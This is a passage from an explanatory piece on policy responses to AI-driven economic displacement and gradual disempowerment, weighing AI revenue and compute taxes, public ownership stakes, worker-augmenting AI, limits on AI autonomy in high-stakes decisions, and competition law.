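Taxes are the most direct way to share the income. An ordinary profits tax would raise little from a developer that loses money, though it would already collect money from the chip makers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on revenue from AI, and spending some of the proceeds to keep people in important sectors. A tax on computing power would be hard to evade because large data centres are difficult to hide. But it would make useful AI more expensive, and companies could build their next data centre in a country without the tax.

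Public ownership would give people a share of profits that grows with the industry. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a fund that usually pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025, so the idea is plausible even in America. But a small stake would not replace wages. If AI companies made $1 trillion a year in profit and paid it all out, a 10% stake would bring in $100 billion, or about $300 per American. People in countries without major AI companies would get nothing unless their governments bought shares abroad.

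Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful than pay them once their work is no longer needed. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more capable, and eventually to give everyone AI that serves them personally. They also want stronger democratic institutions and better defences against AI disasters, so that governments have less reason to centralise control. However, an AI good enough to help with every part of a job may soon be able to do it alone, and an employer would then have little reason to pay for both the worker and the AI.

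Limits on AI autonomy would keep people in charge of certain decisions, such as using lethal force, sentencing a defendant or moving very large sums of money. Kulveit and colleagues propose such limits, along with restrictions on what AI systems may own, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries without the rule may gain an advantage. Rules for courts and police will probably last longer than rules for the whole economy, because they barely reduce output and foreign rivals gain little from breaking them. Limits on armies would be the hardest to keep, because waiting for human approval may mean losing to an enemy that doesn't wait.

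Competition law could stop a developer from buying its rivals or signing exclusive contracts for scarce chips. That would lower prices and make it harder for one company to gain lasting control. It would not prevent gradual disempowerment, since many competing developers can replace workers as thoroughly as one. It could also hinder safety efforts, because an agreement between rivals to slow down may look like a cartel. Regulators who want both competition and caution would probably have to exempt safety agreements and check that companies weren't using them to fix prices.
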